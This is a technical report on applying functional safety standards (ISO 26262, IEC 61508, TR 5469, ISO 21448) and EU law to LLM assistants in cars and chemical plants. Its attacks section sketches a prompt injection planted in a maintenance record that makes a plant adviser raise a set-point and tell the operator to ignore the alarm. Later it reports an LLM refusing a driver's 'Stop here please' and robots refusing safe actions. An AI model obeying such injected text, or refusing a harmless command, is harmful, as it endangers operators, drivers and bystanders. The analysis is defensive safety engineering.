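Suppose the car is in the middle lane of a motorway at 110 km/h. The driver says "stop", the assistant selects a lane change, and there is another car alongside. Under ISO 26262, engineers rate such an event in a *hazard analysis and risk assessment* (HARA), which uses three scales:

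- *Severity* describes the injuries, from S0 (none) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal).
- *Exposure* describes how often the car is in a situation where the failure could hurt someone, from E0 (almost never) to E4 (more than 10% of driving time).
- *Controllability* describes how many drivers or other road users could avoid the harm, from C0 (practically everyone) to C3 (fewer than 90%).

The three ratings together determine the ASIL. The standard's table for events of severity S3 follows. QM (quality management) means that the carmaker's ordinary quality processes are enough.

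| Exposure | C1: at least 99% could avoid harm | C2: 90–99% | C3: fewer than 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1: very rare | QM | QM | ASIL A |
| E2: under 1% of driving time | QM | ASIL A | ASIL B |
| E3: 1–10% | ASIL A | ASIL B | ASIL C |
| E4: over 10% | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |

A side collision at this speed could kill, so the severity is S3. Assuming this car spends more than a tenth of its driving time on motorways with traffic nearby, the exposure is E4. The driver has perhaps a second to notice the movement and steer back, so the controllability is C3, and the three ratings together give ASIL D.

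The LLM's error rate is not part of this calculation. Exposure measures how often the car is on a busy motorway, not how often the model misunderstands "stop", so a carmaker cannot use excellent test results to lower the rating.

The carmaker can lower it by narrowing what the assistant may do. Suppose the assistant can request a lane change only on the approach to a motorway exit, which accounts for 1–10% of driving time. The car also signals for three seconds and then moves across so gently that at least 90% of drivers could stop the lane change in time. Exposure falls to E3 and controllability to C2. Severity stays at S3 because the speed has not changed, so the result is ASIL B.

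These limits have to hold even when the model is wrong, so conventional software or hardware must enforce them. A prompt instruction to change lanes only near exits is not enough, because it relies on the same model that misunderstood "stop". If the enforcing software failed, the car could again swerve anywhere on the motorway, so that software has to meet ASIL D. The carmaker still benefits from this approach, because engineers know how to develop a small position-checking program to ASIL D, while nobody has shown how to do so for an LLM.

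The carmaker could also remove lane changes from the list. The remaining commands would still need their own ratings, because an unrequested stop on a motorway can kill people too.

*Functional Safety Analysis for Infrastructure-Enabled Depot Autonomy System* (2026) shows how limits of this kind are used in a real HARA, although the system it covers is not an LLM. The analysts considered four ways each function of the depot's automated vehicles could fail: loss of function, more than intended, less than intended, and intermittent. They identified eight hazards and rated them at speeds below 10 mph and from 10 to 25 mph, with and without restrictions on people entering the area. A fence and a speed limit protect people whatever the vehicle's software does, provided the vehicle cannot exceed the limit.

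*SAFARI* (2026), a benchmark built from industrial HARAs, notes that ratings of severity, exposure and controllability still depend on expert judgement. Controllability may be especially hard to judge for a car assistant, because a driver who has just given a command expects the car to do something and may mistake the start of a wrong manoeuvre for the right one. Ratings based on how quickly drivers react to an unexpected swerve could then be too optimistic.

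In their own safety argument, Feakins and colleagues chose a different hazardous event, delayed steering. They traced it to the system being too slow or the model doing something other than what the driver intended. They judged the available controls for both causes incomplete and found it unclear how a safety monitor would work.

### Rating the plant adviser

Process engineers more often put numbers on the risk, using *layers of protection analysis* (LOPA). They estimate how often something starts to go wrong, then multiply by the probability that each layer of protection fails:

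accidents per year = initiating events per year × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Here p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities that each layer fails when the plant needs it. All the figures in this example are illustrative:

- A wrong cooling set-point reaches the reactor's controller 0.5 times a year.
- An alarm warns the operator, who fails to correct the problem 1 time in 10.
- A relief valve, which opens mechanically under high pressure, fails 1 time in 100.
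- The company will tolerate one accident in 100,000 years.

With only the alarm and the valve, the plant would have 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0005 accidents a year, or one every 2,000 years. That is 50 times the target. The company therefore adds a safety function that shuts off the feed when the reactor gets too hot, and this function may fail at most 1 time in 50.

IEC 61511, the functional safety standard for process plants, assigns SIL 1 to functions that may fail between 1 time in 10 and 1 time in 100. SIL 2 covers 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, and each further level is ten times stricter. The shut-off function therefore needs SIL 1, but two ordinary changes would raise the requirement to SIL 2.

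| Case | Wrong set-points a year | Alarm fails | Relief valve fails | Accidents a year without the safety function | Safety function may fail | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.5 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 0.0005 | 1 in 50 | SIL 1 |
| Model errs more often | 5 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 0.005 | 1 in 500 | SIL 2 |
| Operator relies on the same LLM | 0.5 | No credit | 1 in 100 | 0.005 | 1 in 500 | SIL 2 |

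The error rate is the least certain number in the table. At one proposal every ten minutes, the adviser makes 52,560 proposals a year, so 0.5 dangerous errors a year is one in about 105,000 proposals, and five a year is one in about 10,500. A test of a few hundred cases is too small to distinguish these rates, but whether the plant needs SIL 1 or SIL 2 depends on which is right. A cautious engineer would plan for the higher rate.

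The alarm's failure rate of 1 in 10 matches the typical value for operator response in *The Digital Divide in Process Safety* (2023). But it applies only if the alarm layer is independent, because LOPA multiplies the probabilities together. *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions* (2025) explains that this is valid only when the layers are independent of each other and of the initiating event.

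Chambers (2016), in *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis*, describes a complete protection layer as "detect – think – do". Suppose the alarm sounds and the operator asks the plant adviser what it means. The alarm has detected the problem and the operator can still act, but the "think" step now depends largely on the LLM that proposed the wrong set-point. If it misread the state of the reactor the first time, it may well give the operator a mistaken reason to dismiss the alarm.

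The operator would still catch some errors, so the true failure probability lies between 1 in 10 and certainty. LOPA has no good way to give partial credit. A fault tree, which maps how combinations of failures lead to an accident, can represent the shared cause, but it needs an estimate of how often the model would mislead the operator after making a mistake. Without one, the safe course is to give the alarm no credit.

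If the model erred five times a year and the operator also relied on it, the safety function would face five demands a year. The same arithmetic gives a limit of 1 failure in 5,000 demands. However, when demands come more than about once a year, engineers limit dangerous failures per hour instead of failures per demand, because the next demand may arrive before a routine test has found a hidden fault.

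### What an ordinary control system may claim

An LLM that sends set-points to the reactor becomes part of the plant's ordinary control system, which IEC 61511 calls the *basic process control system*. The standard limits the reliability that engineers may assume for such a system unless they have developed it to meet functional safety requirements.

When the control system itself causes the problem, the IEC (2003), which publishes the standard, does not allow engineers to assume fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour. Over the 8,760 hours in a year, this comes to 0.0876 failures, or one in about 11 years. In the example, that rate gives 0.0876 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0000876 accidents a year, nearly nine times the target, so the company would need further protection even if the LLM never made a mistake.

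The limit is a best case, and engineers should not treat it as an estimate. Many LOPA studies assume a standard 0.1 failures a year for a control loop. Engineers who kept that figure after adding the plant adviser would understate the risk by a factor of five in the starting case, and by a factor of 50 if the model made five dangerous errors a year.

Another limit applies when the control system acts as a layer of protection, for example by rejecting set-points above a maximum. The 2003 edition let engineers claim that such a layer reduces risk by a factor of less than 10, and the current edition allows a factor of up to 10. Engineers therefore could not claim a factor of 100 for an LLM that checks set-points inside the control system, even if it caught 99% of errors in tests.

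The current edition also limits how many of these layers count. In the *Functional Safety Podcast* (2025) from Kenexis, a safety consultancy, committee member Ed Marszal explains that if the control system caused the problem, engineers may claim only one protection layer that runs through it. If something else caused it, such as a failed pump, they may claim two. The layers need separate sensors, input cards and output cards, and may share little more than the processor. A standby controller does not count as independent, because it shares parts and undetected faults with the main one.

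In the plant example, the control system is the cause because it loads the adviser's wrong set-point. The company may then take credit for either an alarm that runs through the control system or a set-point limit inside it, but not both.

Britain's regulator has been stricter about alarms. Chambers, who worked at its laboratory, said the regulator would not accept credit for an operator who relies on the control system's own sensor and alarm display. The starting case would meet this rule only if the alarm had its own temperature sensor and display.

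### Attackers and misuse

LOPA treats failures as random events that happen at some average rate, but an attacker can choose when to strike and cause several failures at once. *Cyber LOPA* (2020) points out that once the analysis includes cyber-attacks, engineers can no longer assume that the control system and the safety system fail independently.

An LLM makes such a combined attack easier to imagine, because a single piece of text can cause the initiating event and disable the alarm layer. Suppose an attacker adds two sentences to a maintenance record, one instructing the adviser to propose warmer cooling water and the other stating that the high-temperature alarm has a known sensor fault. The adviser raises the set-point and, when the alarm sounds, advises the operator to ignore it.

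If the safety function and relief valve still work as in the starting case, such an attack has a 1 in 50 × 1 in 100 = 1 in 5,000 chance of ending in an accident. One successful attack every 20 years would use up the target of one accident in 100,000 years, leaving no room for ordinary errors. The relief valve is valuable here because it responds to pressure, so an attacker's text in the maintenance records cannot affect it. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, recommends diverse technology such as relief valves and prefers simple solutions to complex ones.

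Carmakers usually study attacks in a separate *threat analysis and risk assessment* (TARA). *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) describes earlier work that applied TARA to perception in driverless cars, including attacks on traffic signs. An attack on a car assistant could be a voice on the radio or a text message that the system reads aloud. The hazard is still a change into an occupied lane, with the same severity, exposure and controllability. Engineers can therefore keep one list of hazards and add hostile inputs to the causes of each.

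Misuse can occur without an attacker. A driver in a hurry may tell the car to overtake before a blind bend, or a child in the back may shout "stop" for fun. Engineers have to include such behaviour in the risk assessment when they can reasonably foresee it.

In *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) carried out a hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) for SimLingo, a research model that drives a simulated car and accepts conversational text instructions. The HARA covers five functions and nine driving situations, including junctions, overtaking and reversing. For each situation, they considered what a dangerous instruction could do, such as an order to reverse when people are standing behind the car. They also added "safe events", which describe what should happen when the instruction is reasonable. A conventional HARA doesn't include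 these, but they are needed here because a car that rejects every instruction would also reject "stop". *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026) reports the same problem in humanoid robots, where the LLMs in charge range from refusing safe actions to breaking safety rules.

The SimLingo analysis has an important weakness as a template for real cars, because it relies on the model to guard against its own misuse. One of the five functions in the analysis is rejecting dangerous instructions, and the safety case depends on showing that SimLingo does this. The argument also applies only to a simulated car with a camera as its sensor.

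### When the range of inputs is open

A HARA begins with a list of functions. *ARGOS* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that this approach fails for robots that follow everyday language, because people can ask for an effectively unlimited range of tasks. Some hazards appear only when tasks and surroundings combine. In one of the paper's examples, a robot is carrying hot soup when a child runs in front of it. An emergency stop is the usual protection against a collision, but here it would throw the soup over the child. Engineers who analysed collisions and hot liquids separately could miss this hazard.

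The team's software breaks a situation into physical properties, such as the child's unpredictable movement and the soup's heat, and has an LLM consider up to three risk factors together. It turned 48 starting situations into 365 hazard scenarios. That is far more than most people would write by hand, but the scenarios still come from situations that the researchers chose.

*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) instead proposes examining each command when it arrives. Before the robot makes a plan, an LLM looks for physical, psychological, operational and consequential hazards in the task, the surroundings and the user, giving 12 combinations. Engineers therefore don't have to foresee every command, but they cannot count the hazard analysis as protection when they rate the risk, because an LLM performs it.

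The car assistant is simpler to analyse because its outputs are limited, even though its inputs are not. If it can select only six manoeuvres, engineers can ask the four STPA questions about each one in each of nine driving situations, giving 216 cases that a small team can work through. The analysis shows which manoeuvres are dangerous and when, but not how often drivers' words will lead to them.

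This method works less well for a VLA model, which can output any trajectory, and for a plant adviser that answers questions in free text. Operators may start to ask the adviser about matters outside its definition, such as whether it is safe to bypass a trip for an hour during maintenance. The adviser would probably answer, and an analysis of its cooling set-points would not cover that answer. Bloomfield and Rushby warn more generally that engineers often set the boundary of a system too narrowly, and that natural language draws AI further into people's work than its designers expect. They call for new hazard analysis methods suited to AI. Until such methods exist, the company has to keep checking how operators actually use the adviser, and repeat the analysis when that use changes.

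## What industrial safety standards and law require

Once a risk assessment has set the safety integrity level (SIL) for a safety function, the company must show that the function achieves that level. For software, companies do this mainly by following prescribed development methods, few of which fit an LLM.

### How IEC 61508 justifies software

IEC 61508 assesses hardware numerically. The draft third edition, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (IEC, 2025), limits the reliability engineers may claim for any single safety system. They may claim no better than one dangerous failure in 100,000 demands for a system that acts only occasionally, or one dangerous failure in a billion hours for a system that acts often or continuously. Engineers estimate the hardware's share of these failures from how often each part breaks.

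Software doesn't wear out, so its failures are systematic. According to the draft, engineers generally cannot put a probability on such failures, so a company that has met all the standard's requirements for a safety function may treat the numerical target as achieved. The company therefore bases its safety claim for the software on how it was built and does not have to measure how often it fails.

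Part 3 of the standard contains the software requirements. It grades development techniques by *systematic capability*, a scale from 1 to 4 that matches the four SILs. For example, in the 2010 edition, which is still in force, tests that run every statement in the program at least once are recommended at SIL 1 and highly recommended from SIL 2. Tests that take every branch are highly recommended from SIL 3. At SIL 4, the tests should also show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. A company that leaves out a highly recommended technique has to justify this to its assessor.

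The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 mentions artificial intelligence only as a way to correct faults in a running system, and advises against it at SIL 2 and above. Some other functional safety standards explicitly forbid AI, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report usually called TR 5469.

### Five techniques applied to a model's weights

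An LLM component contains much ordinary software, such as the program that runs the network and the code that assembles the prompt. Engineers can develop that software under IEC 61508 in the usual way. The difficulty is with the weights, the numerical parameters set by training, because they determine nearly all of the model's behaviour.

| Technique | Purpose | Can the weights satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
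| Complete specification | Lets an engineer judge any output as right or wrong | Not at all for open-ended requests; in part for limits on the output |
| Structured design | Lets engineers check one function at a time | Not at all |
| Code review | Lets a second person find mistakes by reading | Not at all |
| Coverage testing | Shows that no part of the program escaped the tests | In form, but not in purpose |
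| Traceability | Links each part of the software to the requirement behind it | In part |

TR 5469 lists the lack of a specification written in advance among the problems of verifying AI. The company that installs the plant adviser can specify the permitted range of set-points, their format and the time allowed for an answer, but not the right set-point for every state of the reactor. If it could, it would program that rule directly instead of using an LLM.

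*Structured design* fails for a related reason, which ISO/IEC call the non-separability of particular behaviour. The network has layers, and the code that runs them may be modular, but no layer is dedicated to cooling or lane changes. Retraining the adviser to correct its mistakes about cooling can therefore also change its answers about feed rates. According to IEC's summary of the final draft (2026), the third edition of IEC 61508-3 adds requirements on regression testing, which means repeating old tests after a change. Engineers can often show that a change to conventional software leaves most functions untouched and repeat only some of the tests, but for an LLM they would have to repeat them all.

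*Code review* is impractical for models this large. A reviewer who looked at one parameter a second would need 63 years to get through the two billion in NVIDIA's Alpamayo 2 Edge, and would learn very little, because a single parameter rarely means anything without the others.

*Coverage testing* is the most misleading of the five, because an LLM can pass it easily. In a conventional program, "if the temperature exceeds 180 °C, close the valve" is a separate path, and a coverage report shows whether any test has taken it. Most language models run practically the same calculations for every token, whatever the text is about. One question about the weather could therefore exercise nearly all the code that runs the network, and the report would show high coverage even if no test had involved the reactor.

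*Traceability* works in only one direction. A company can link a safety requirement to its test cases, to any training examples the company added and to the exact version of the model, but it cannot trace a weight in the model back to the requirement that justifies it.

The standard's usual route therefore cannot establish a systematic capability for the weights. A model that keeps learning in service would be even harder to justify. ISO/IEC warn that earlier verification loses its value as the model's behaviour drifts from what engineers tested. A deployer can avoid this problem by keeping the weights fixed.

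### Technology classes and usage levels

ISO and IEC published TR 5469 in January 2024 to help developers use AI in safety functions. It contains advice, not requirements. It sorts each use of AI by how well existing safety methods cover the technology and how close the technology is to a safety function.

The first scale has three technology classes:

- *Class I*: engineers can develop and review the technology using existing functional safety standards. A simple formula fitted to well-understood physics might qualify.
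- *Class II*: existing standards are not enough, but engineers can identify additional methods that give the technology the properties it needs. A small network that detects a hand near a blade, under fixed lighting, might qualify.
- *Class III*: engineers cannot identify a sufficient set of methods.

The second scale has six usage levels.

| Level | Where the AI is | Example with an LLM |
|---|---|---|
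| A1 | In a safety-related system, where it can make decisions automatically | Decides when a robot must stop for a person |
| A2 | In a safety-related system, without automatic decisions | Diagnoses a faulty sensor in the reactor's trip system for a technician |
| B1 | Only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | Writes the code for the reactor trip |
| B2 | Only in development, without automatic decisions | Drafts questions for the reactor's safety study |
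| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | Proposes set-points that change how often the trip has to act |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | Summarises manuals on an office network with no route to the controls |

The level depends on how the company uses the model, so one LLM can have several levels. The plant adviser is normally at level C. ISO/IEC's example of that level is an AI technique that changes the demand rate on a safety system, as the adviser's wrong set-points do. But if the company takes credit for an alarm that operators ask the adviser to interpret, the adviser is at level A2.

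IEC 61508 can apply to a system that only advises, even if a person makes the final decision. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) lists decision-support tools among the systems the standard can cover, if their wrong results may affect safety.

By the same reasoning, the car assistant is at level C if independent software, developed to the required integrity, limits every manoeuvre it selects. It is at A1 if its choice goes straight to the steering, or if the carmaker relies on it to reject dangerous requests. An entertainment assistant reaches level D only through real separation, for example by a hypervisor, which isolates programs running on the same computer.

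The class is harder to settle. The weights failed most of the tests for class I, so the choice is between II and III.

 

Class III is currently the better fit for a general-purpose LLM that makes safety decisions. TR 5469 offers a fallback for technology that cannot comply directly with existing standards. Engineers divide the AI system's creation and use into three stages (broadly, gathering data, building the model and running it) and set acceptance criteria for each. A company that buys an LLM controls only the last stage and usually has little evidence about the first two.

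A narrower component could more plausibly be assigned to class II. If the company trained a small language model itself, gave it every relevant sensor reading and let it choose from only six commands, engineers could examine the training data and test each command systematically. They would still have to show that those methods are sufficient, which nobody has yet done for an LLM at any SIL.

Some specialists object to the classes themselves. In KAN's *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, written while TR 5469 was still a draft, André Steimers and Thomas Bömer of Germany's Institute for Occupational Safety and Health pointed out that a technology's class depends only on compliance with present or future standards, not on its own features. An unchanged LLM could therefore move from class III to class II when a committee publishes suitable methods. They also noted that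 the usage levels ignore how dangerous the whole machine is, so a company still needs its own risk assessment for that.

### What the third edition covers

The draft of IEC 61508-1 adds these classes to the main standard. It applies to class I software, and to class II software together with the additional requirements of ISO/IEC TS 22440, a series of technical specifications that builds on TR 5469.

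The scope clause neither includes nor expressly excludes class III software. Class III appears only in a note, which allows engineers to apply SILs to the hardware that runs software of any class. A supplier could therefore truthfully advertise a SIL 3 computer for running an LLM. The rating would cover failures of the computer but would give no assurance about the model's answers.

A company making a safety claim has to show that it has met all the relevant requirements, and the draft contains none for making class III software acceptable. The argument that whatever the committee did not exclude is permitted is therefore a weak basis for such a claim.

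The draft of Part 3 is worded differently. On the website of BSI, the British standards body, its scope reads "Does apply to" class I and then, after a semicolon, "software technology class II and III". Read literally, this covers all three classes. The clause does not make TS 22440 a condition for class II, and a note only refers readers to TS 22440 for details.

However, the sentence looks like an unfinished edit. Two of its words have run together, and Parts 1 and 3 cite different clause numbers for the class definitions. In IEC's draft of Part 4 (2025), one of the clause numbers cited in Part 1 leads to "direct verification", a term about software tools. Part 3 must also be used together with Part 1. It would therefore be unwise to rely on the sentence's semicolon to certify a class III model.

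Two other changes matter for LLMs. Part 1 requires engineers to consider malicious and unauthorised actions in the hazard analysis, which for an LLM should include prompt injection. Part 3 will have a separate annex on "data driven systems", but in the 2025 draft this kind of guidance applies to systems configured by data, such as a table of alarm limits, and not to software that has learned from data.

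IEC had not published either part by early December 2026. It registered the final draft of Part 3 on 1 June, and voting on both parts closed on 13 November. IEC's catalogue entry for Part 1 (2026) still lists the new edition as in development. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. The public summary of the final draft mentions a clarification about AI classes but does not reproduce the clause, so it does not show whether the committee changed the wording on class III.

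TS 22440 is further behind. The comment period for the committee draft of its third part, which contains worked examples, closed in April 2026, and ISO/IEC's project record shows no later stage. The requirements are in the first part, which DIN, the German standards body, lists as a project. If edition 3 appears first, it will depend on an unfinished document for class II software.

### The advice of the cyber-security agencies

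Plant operators already have more direct advice in the guidance on AI in operational technology that CISA, ASD's ACSC and their partner agencies published in December 2025. It expressly imposes no requirements, but a company that ignored it might struggle to justify that decision after an accident.

The agencies judge that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT because AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and can invent information that operators then rely on. Both objections concern present performance, so better evidence could in principle weaken them.

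The rest of the guidance deals mainly with how to limit the damage:

- *Testing* should begin on equipment built for the purpose, then move to more realistic systems that include real hardware. The AI should reach the working plant only after sufficient testing elsewhere.
- *Failsafes* should return the process to conventional automation or manual operation. Operators should set thresholds for switching back, for example when the AI's performance falls too low, and add the AI's new ways of failing to their safety procedures.
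- *Active control* by AI should be limited unless a person is involved in the decision. The agencies warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them.
- *Data* should preferably flow out of the OT network to the AI, without giving the AI a permanent connection back in.

This guidance suggests that the plant adviser should receive copies of the reactor's readings and display its proposals on a separate screen. An adviser that loaded set-points itself would depart from the guidance unless a person approved them or stepped in at defined limits. The agencies do not say how many tests are enough or where to set the thresholds. They also acknowledge that current AI standards are mostly written for office IT.

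### The case for a less restrictive reading

The agencies' statement covers safety decisions and does not ban LLMs from plants. The same guidance allows AI to support operators' decisions. TR 5469 goes further, with the stated purpose of helping developers use AI within safety functions.

Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman (2026), in *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model*, give a technical argument for a milder view. They point out that an LLM may reason soundly and still give a dangerous answer because it lacks information. For example, "Set machine speed to 100 RPM" is acceptable when the light curtain, a beam that detects people, is clear, but dangerous when somebody has interrupted the beam. A model that receives only the command cannot tell these cases apart.

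The researchers tested this with 15 pairs of cases, each combining the same command with one safe and one unsafe machine state. A model scored only if it judged both cases correctly. A model that always gives the same answer to the same text must get one of the two wrong. Guessing randomly doesn't improve the expected result. If the model allows the command with probability q, its expected number of correct answers is q + (1 − q) = 1 out of two.

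| Judge | Correct pairs, command only | Correct pairs, with rules and machine state |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 0 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 1 of 15 | 11 of 15 |
| Mistral 7B | 0 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Simple program that applies the rules | Not tested | 15 of 15 |

Missing information caused many of the errors. Qwen and Llama each succeeded once without the machine state because of random variation between runs. When the researchers swapped the two states in each pair, the best model reversed both answers correctly in 14 of 15 pairs, so it was responding to the values. The models tested were small, and the strongest models available in late 2026 might do better.

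The perfect score in the last row of the table weakens the case for having an LLM make the decision. The score is not independent proof that the program is safe, because the same rules defined the right answers. But if engineers know the rules, a short program can apply them without an LLM, and they can develop that program under IEC 61508. They have no reliable way to check an LLM's decision when they don't know the rules. Taukoor and colleagues conclude that such decisions need current machine readings and rules from validated sources.

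Others would admit LLMs based on measured behaviour. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) proposes measures such as how often an agent takes unsafe actions, whether it waits for confirmation and whether people can interrupt it. These measures could support a functional safety analysis but do not replace the standard's requirements. *ADMITBench* (2026), a framework for deciding which LLM advice a plant may accept, still requires a safety review at each site, validated plant models, operator training and approval by an accountable person.

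For robots, *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) asks whether certified control layers can constrain the model's decisions, which seems a more promising question than whether the model can be certified. The strongest version of the milder reading therefore leaves the safety function to conventional equipment and lets the LLM advise, or even control, within limits the equipment enforces. This is compatible with the agencies' sentence and puts the LLM at level C.

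### What EU law demands

Standards are usually voluntary, but a manufacturer that sells machines in the European Union must obey two laws that deal with AI. Meeting IEC 61508 does not by itself prove compliance with either law. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* noted in 2022 that IEC 61508 was not a *harmonised* standard. A product that meets a harmonised standard is legally presumed to conform.

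| Law | AI it covers here | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 | Machine-learning components that perform safety functions in machinery | 20 January 2027 |
| AI Act, critical infrastructure | Safety components in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity | 2 December 2027, postponed from 2 August 2026 |
| AI Act, regulated products | Safety components of products, such as pressure equipment, that need outside assessment | 2 August 2028, postponed from 2 August 2027 |

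Under the Machinery Regulation, manufacturers cannot simply declare that a safety component complies if it uses machine learning and has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". They must involve a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products. The control system must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space and record data about safety-related decisions. The manufacturer must keep this data available for a year. People must be able to correct the machine at any time.

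The Regulation does not define "self-evolving", but the term plainly covers a model that continues to learn in service. Whether it covers an LLM with fixed weights is less clear, because the model's behaviour came from machine learning but no longer changes. A manufacturer that wants to use such an LLM in a safety function would be prudent to plan for outside assessment.

The AI Act classes the safety components in the table as high-risk. Their providers must manage risks throughout the system's life, control the quality of training and test data, keep technical documentation and automatic logs, and design for human oversight. They must achieve suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Providers can normally carry out the conformity assessment themselves for critical infrastructure. The postponed dates come from the 2026 amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI.

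Those amendments treat machinery as a special case. Under the compromise that negotiators reached in May 2026, machinery would no longer fall directly under the AI Act, and the Commission would instead add AI requirements under the Machinery Regulation. Machine builders should check the consolidated texts of both laws to see which rules an assessor will apply.

The Act covers plant advisers unevenly. Chemical production is not on its list of critical infrastructure, so an adviser for a chemical reactor would probably be high-risk only if it were a safety component of a regulated product, such as the pressure vessel. The same software in a gas or water supply network could be high-risk through the infrastructure list, depending largely on whether it counts as a safety component. The Act's general definition of that term includes parts whose failure endangers people or property, which could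 cover an adviser that TR 5469 places outside the safety function. A recital on critical infrastructure gives a narrower description, limited to systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people. A company that relies on the narrower description should record its reasons before the adviser starts proposing set-points.

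## What road-vehicle standards and law require

Carmakers seldom apply IEC 61508 directly and instead use three documents written for road vehicles. ISO 26262 covers harm caused by malfunctioning electronics. ISO 21448 covers harm caused by functions that work as designed but are not good enough, such as a camera that cannot pick out a pedestrian against a low sun. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adapts both to parts that contain AI. None of the three is law, but the authorities that approve vehicles increasingly expect the kind of evidence they describe.

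### One refused command under three standards

In the York tests, GPT-3.5 Turbo responded to "Stop here please" with a refusal to help. If a car assistant did the same on a town street, the car would keep going when the driver expected it to stop.

Under ISO 26262, engineers would look for a fault in the equipment or the program, such as a dead microphone, a crashed program, a memory error that altered one of the model's weights, or a stop script that never reached the brakes. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 7* covers hazards caused by malfunctioning behaviour but excludes the nominal performance of the electronics. The engineers would give the hazard an ASIL and add protections to match, such as error-correcting memory and a timer that detects when the program has frozen. None of these protections would have helped in York, where the equipment worked as designed.

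Whether the refusal is a malfunction is debatable. The carmaker intended the assistant to stop the car on request, so a refusal looks like a systematic fault. If so, ISO 26262's software requirements apply to the weights, although they suit weights no better than IEC 61508's requirements do. The other reading is that the network computed what its training led it to compute, and the function was inadequate. Carvalho and colleagues follow this second reading for driver assistance in general, and place hazards that arise without any fault under ISO 21448. Either reading is defensible, provided that the carmaker doesn't use it to avoid the work that the other would require.

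ISO 21448 covers the *safety of the intended functionality* (SOTIF). Engineers look for a weakness in the function and for the *triggering condition* that exposes it. Here the weakness is that the model's training makes it refuse some harmless requests. The triggering condition might be the word "please", the word "here" or something in the hidden prompt, and engineers would have to vary each to find out.

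The engineers would then change the function. A small conventional speech recogniser could send the word "stop" straight to the braking software, bypassing the LLM. This creates another SOTIF problem, because "don't stop" and "turn left at the bus stop" contain the same word, and an unrequested stop can also kill. The engineers must also consider foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who is used to voice control and no longer keeps a foot near the brake. Delay belongs under the same standard, where Feakins and colleagues assess it, because a system with no fault can still stop the vehicle three seconds late.

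ISO/PAS 8800 would lead to a requirement on the LLM component itself. For example, the component might have to select the stop script within one second, and never refuse, for any phrase a driver would ordinarily use to mean "stop". The carmaker would then need data, tests and an argument to show that the component meets this requirement, and a way to detect failures in service. The requirement is difficult to verify because nobody can list all the phrases it covers.

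### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether the system's behaviour in them is hazardous.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1: the driver says "stop" and the assistant stops the car | Area 2: the driver says "stop here please" and the assistant refuses |
| **Unknown** | Area 4: the driver uses a dialect phrase nobody has tested, and the assistant happens to understand it | Area 3: the driver uses a phrase nobody has tested, and the assistant takes it for a request to change lane |

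The refusal was in area 3 until the York researchers' spoken command revealed it and moved it to area 2. A successful repair would move it to area 1. The goal is to shrink areas 2 and 3 until the remaining risk is acceptable. Engineers can count and repair the entries in area 2, but they can only argue that area 3 is small enough based on how hard they have searched and how rarely they still find anything new.

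That argument is easier to make for a camera than for a language model. Engineers can describe most braking scenarios by quantities such as speed, distance, rain and light. If a car brakes for a pedestrian at 40 km/h and at 60 km/h, it will probably do so at 50, so each test is also evidence about similar cases. Wording has no comparable scale. "Stop", "pull up by the blue door" and "whoa" can mean much the same thing, but a correct response to one is weak evidence about the others. Engineers also have to consider each phrase in each traffic situation, because an instruction like "keep going" is harmless on an empty street but dangerous at a red light.

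A formula from the statistician I. J. Good, who built on an idea of Alan Turing's, gives a rough measure of how much remains unknown:

probability that the next command is new ≈ n₁/N

N is the number of commands recorded, and n₁ is the number of phrases that occur exactly once among them. As an invented example, suppose a carmaker records 100,000 commands, and 15,000 phrases occur only once. If future drivers talk like the recorded ones, about 15% of future commands will use wording that is not in the records. If the assistant responded dangerously to one in 1,000 of these new phrases, that would be one dangerous response in about 6,700 commands, all from area 3. The formula does not estimate how many new phrases would get a dangerous response, which is the number a safety engineer most needs.

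Engineers can't fully rely on the known areas either. When the carmaker installs a different model, they need to retest the phrases they had placed in area 1. Some scenes are also hard to place, as disagreements between models in the tests by Carvalho and colleagues showed. Carvalho and colleagues argue that the standards acknowledge such uncertainty but leave open how engineers should expose and compare it in daily work. Their method uses fixed excerpts of recorded driving, fixed prompts and numerical answers so that engineers can measure disagreement between models. It can flag a doubtful scenario but can't determine which model is right.

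### The life cycle in ISO/PAS 8800

ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI in series-production road vehicles other than mopeds. It has a wider scope than ISO 21448, which applies where safety depends on the system's awareness of its surroundings. For example, an engine controller that uses AI to improve its performance falls under ISO/PAS 8800 but not ISO 21448.

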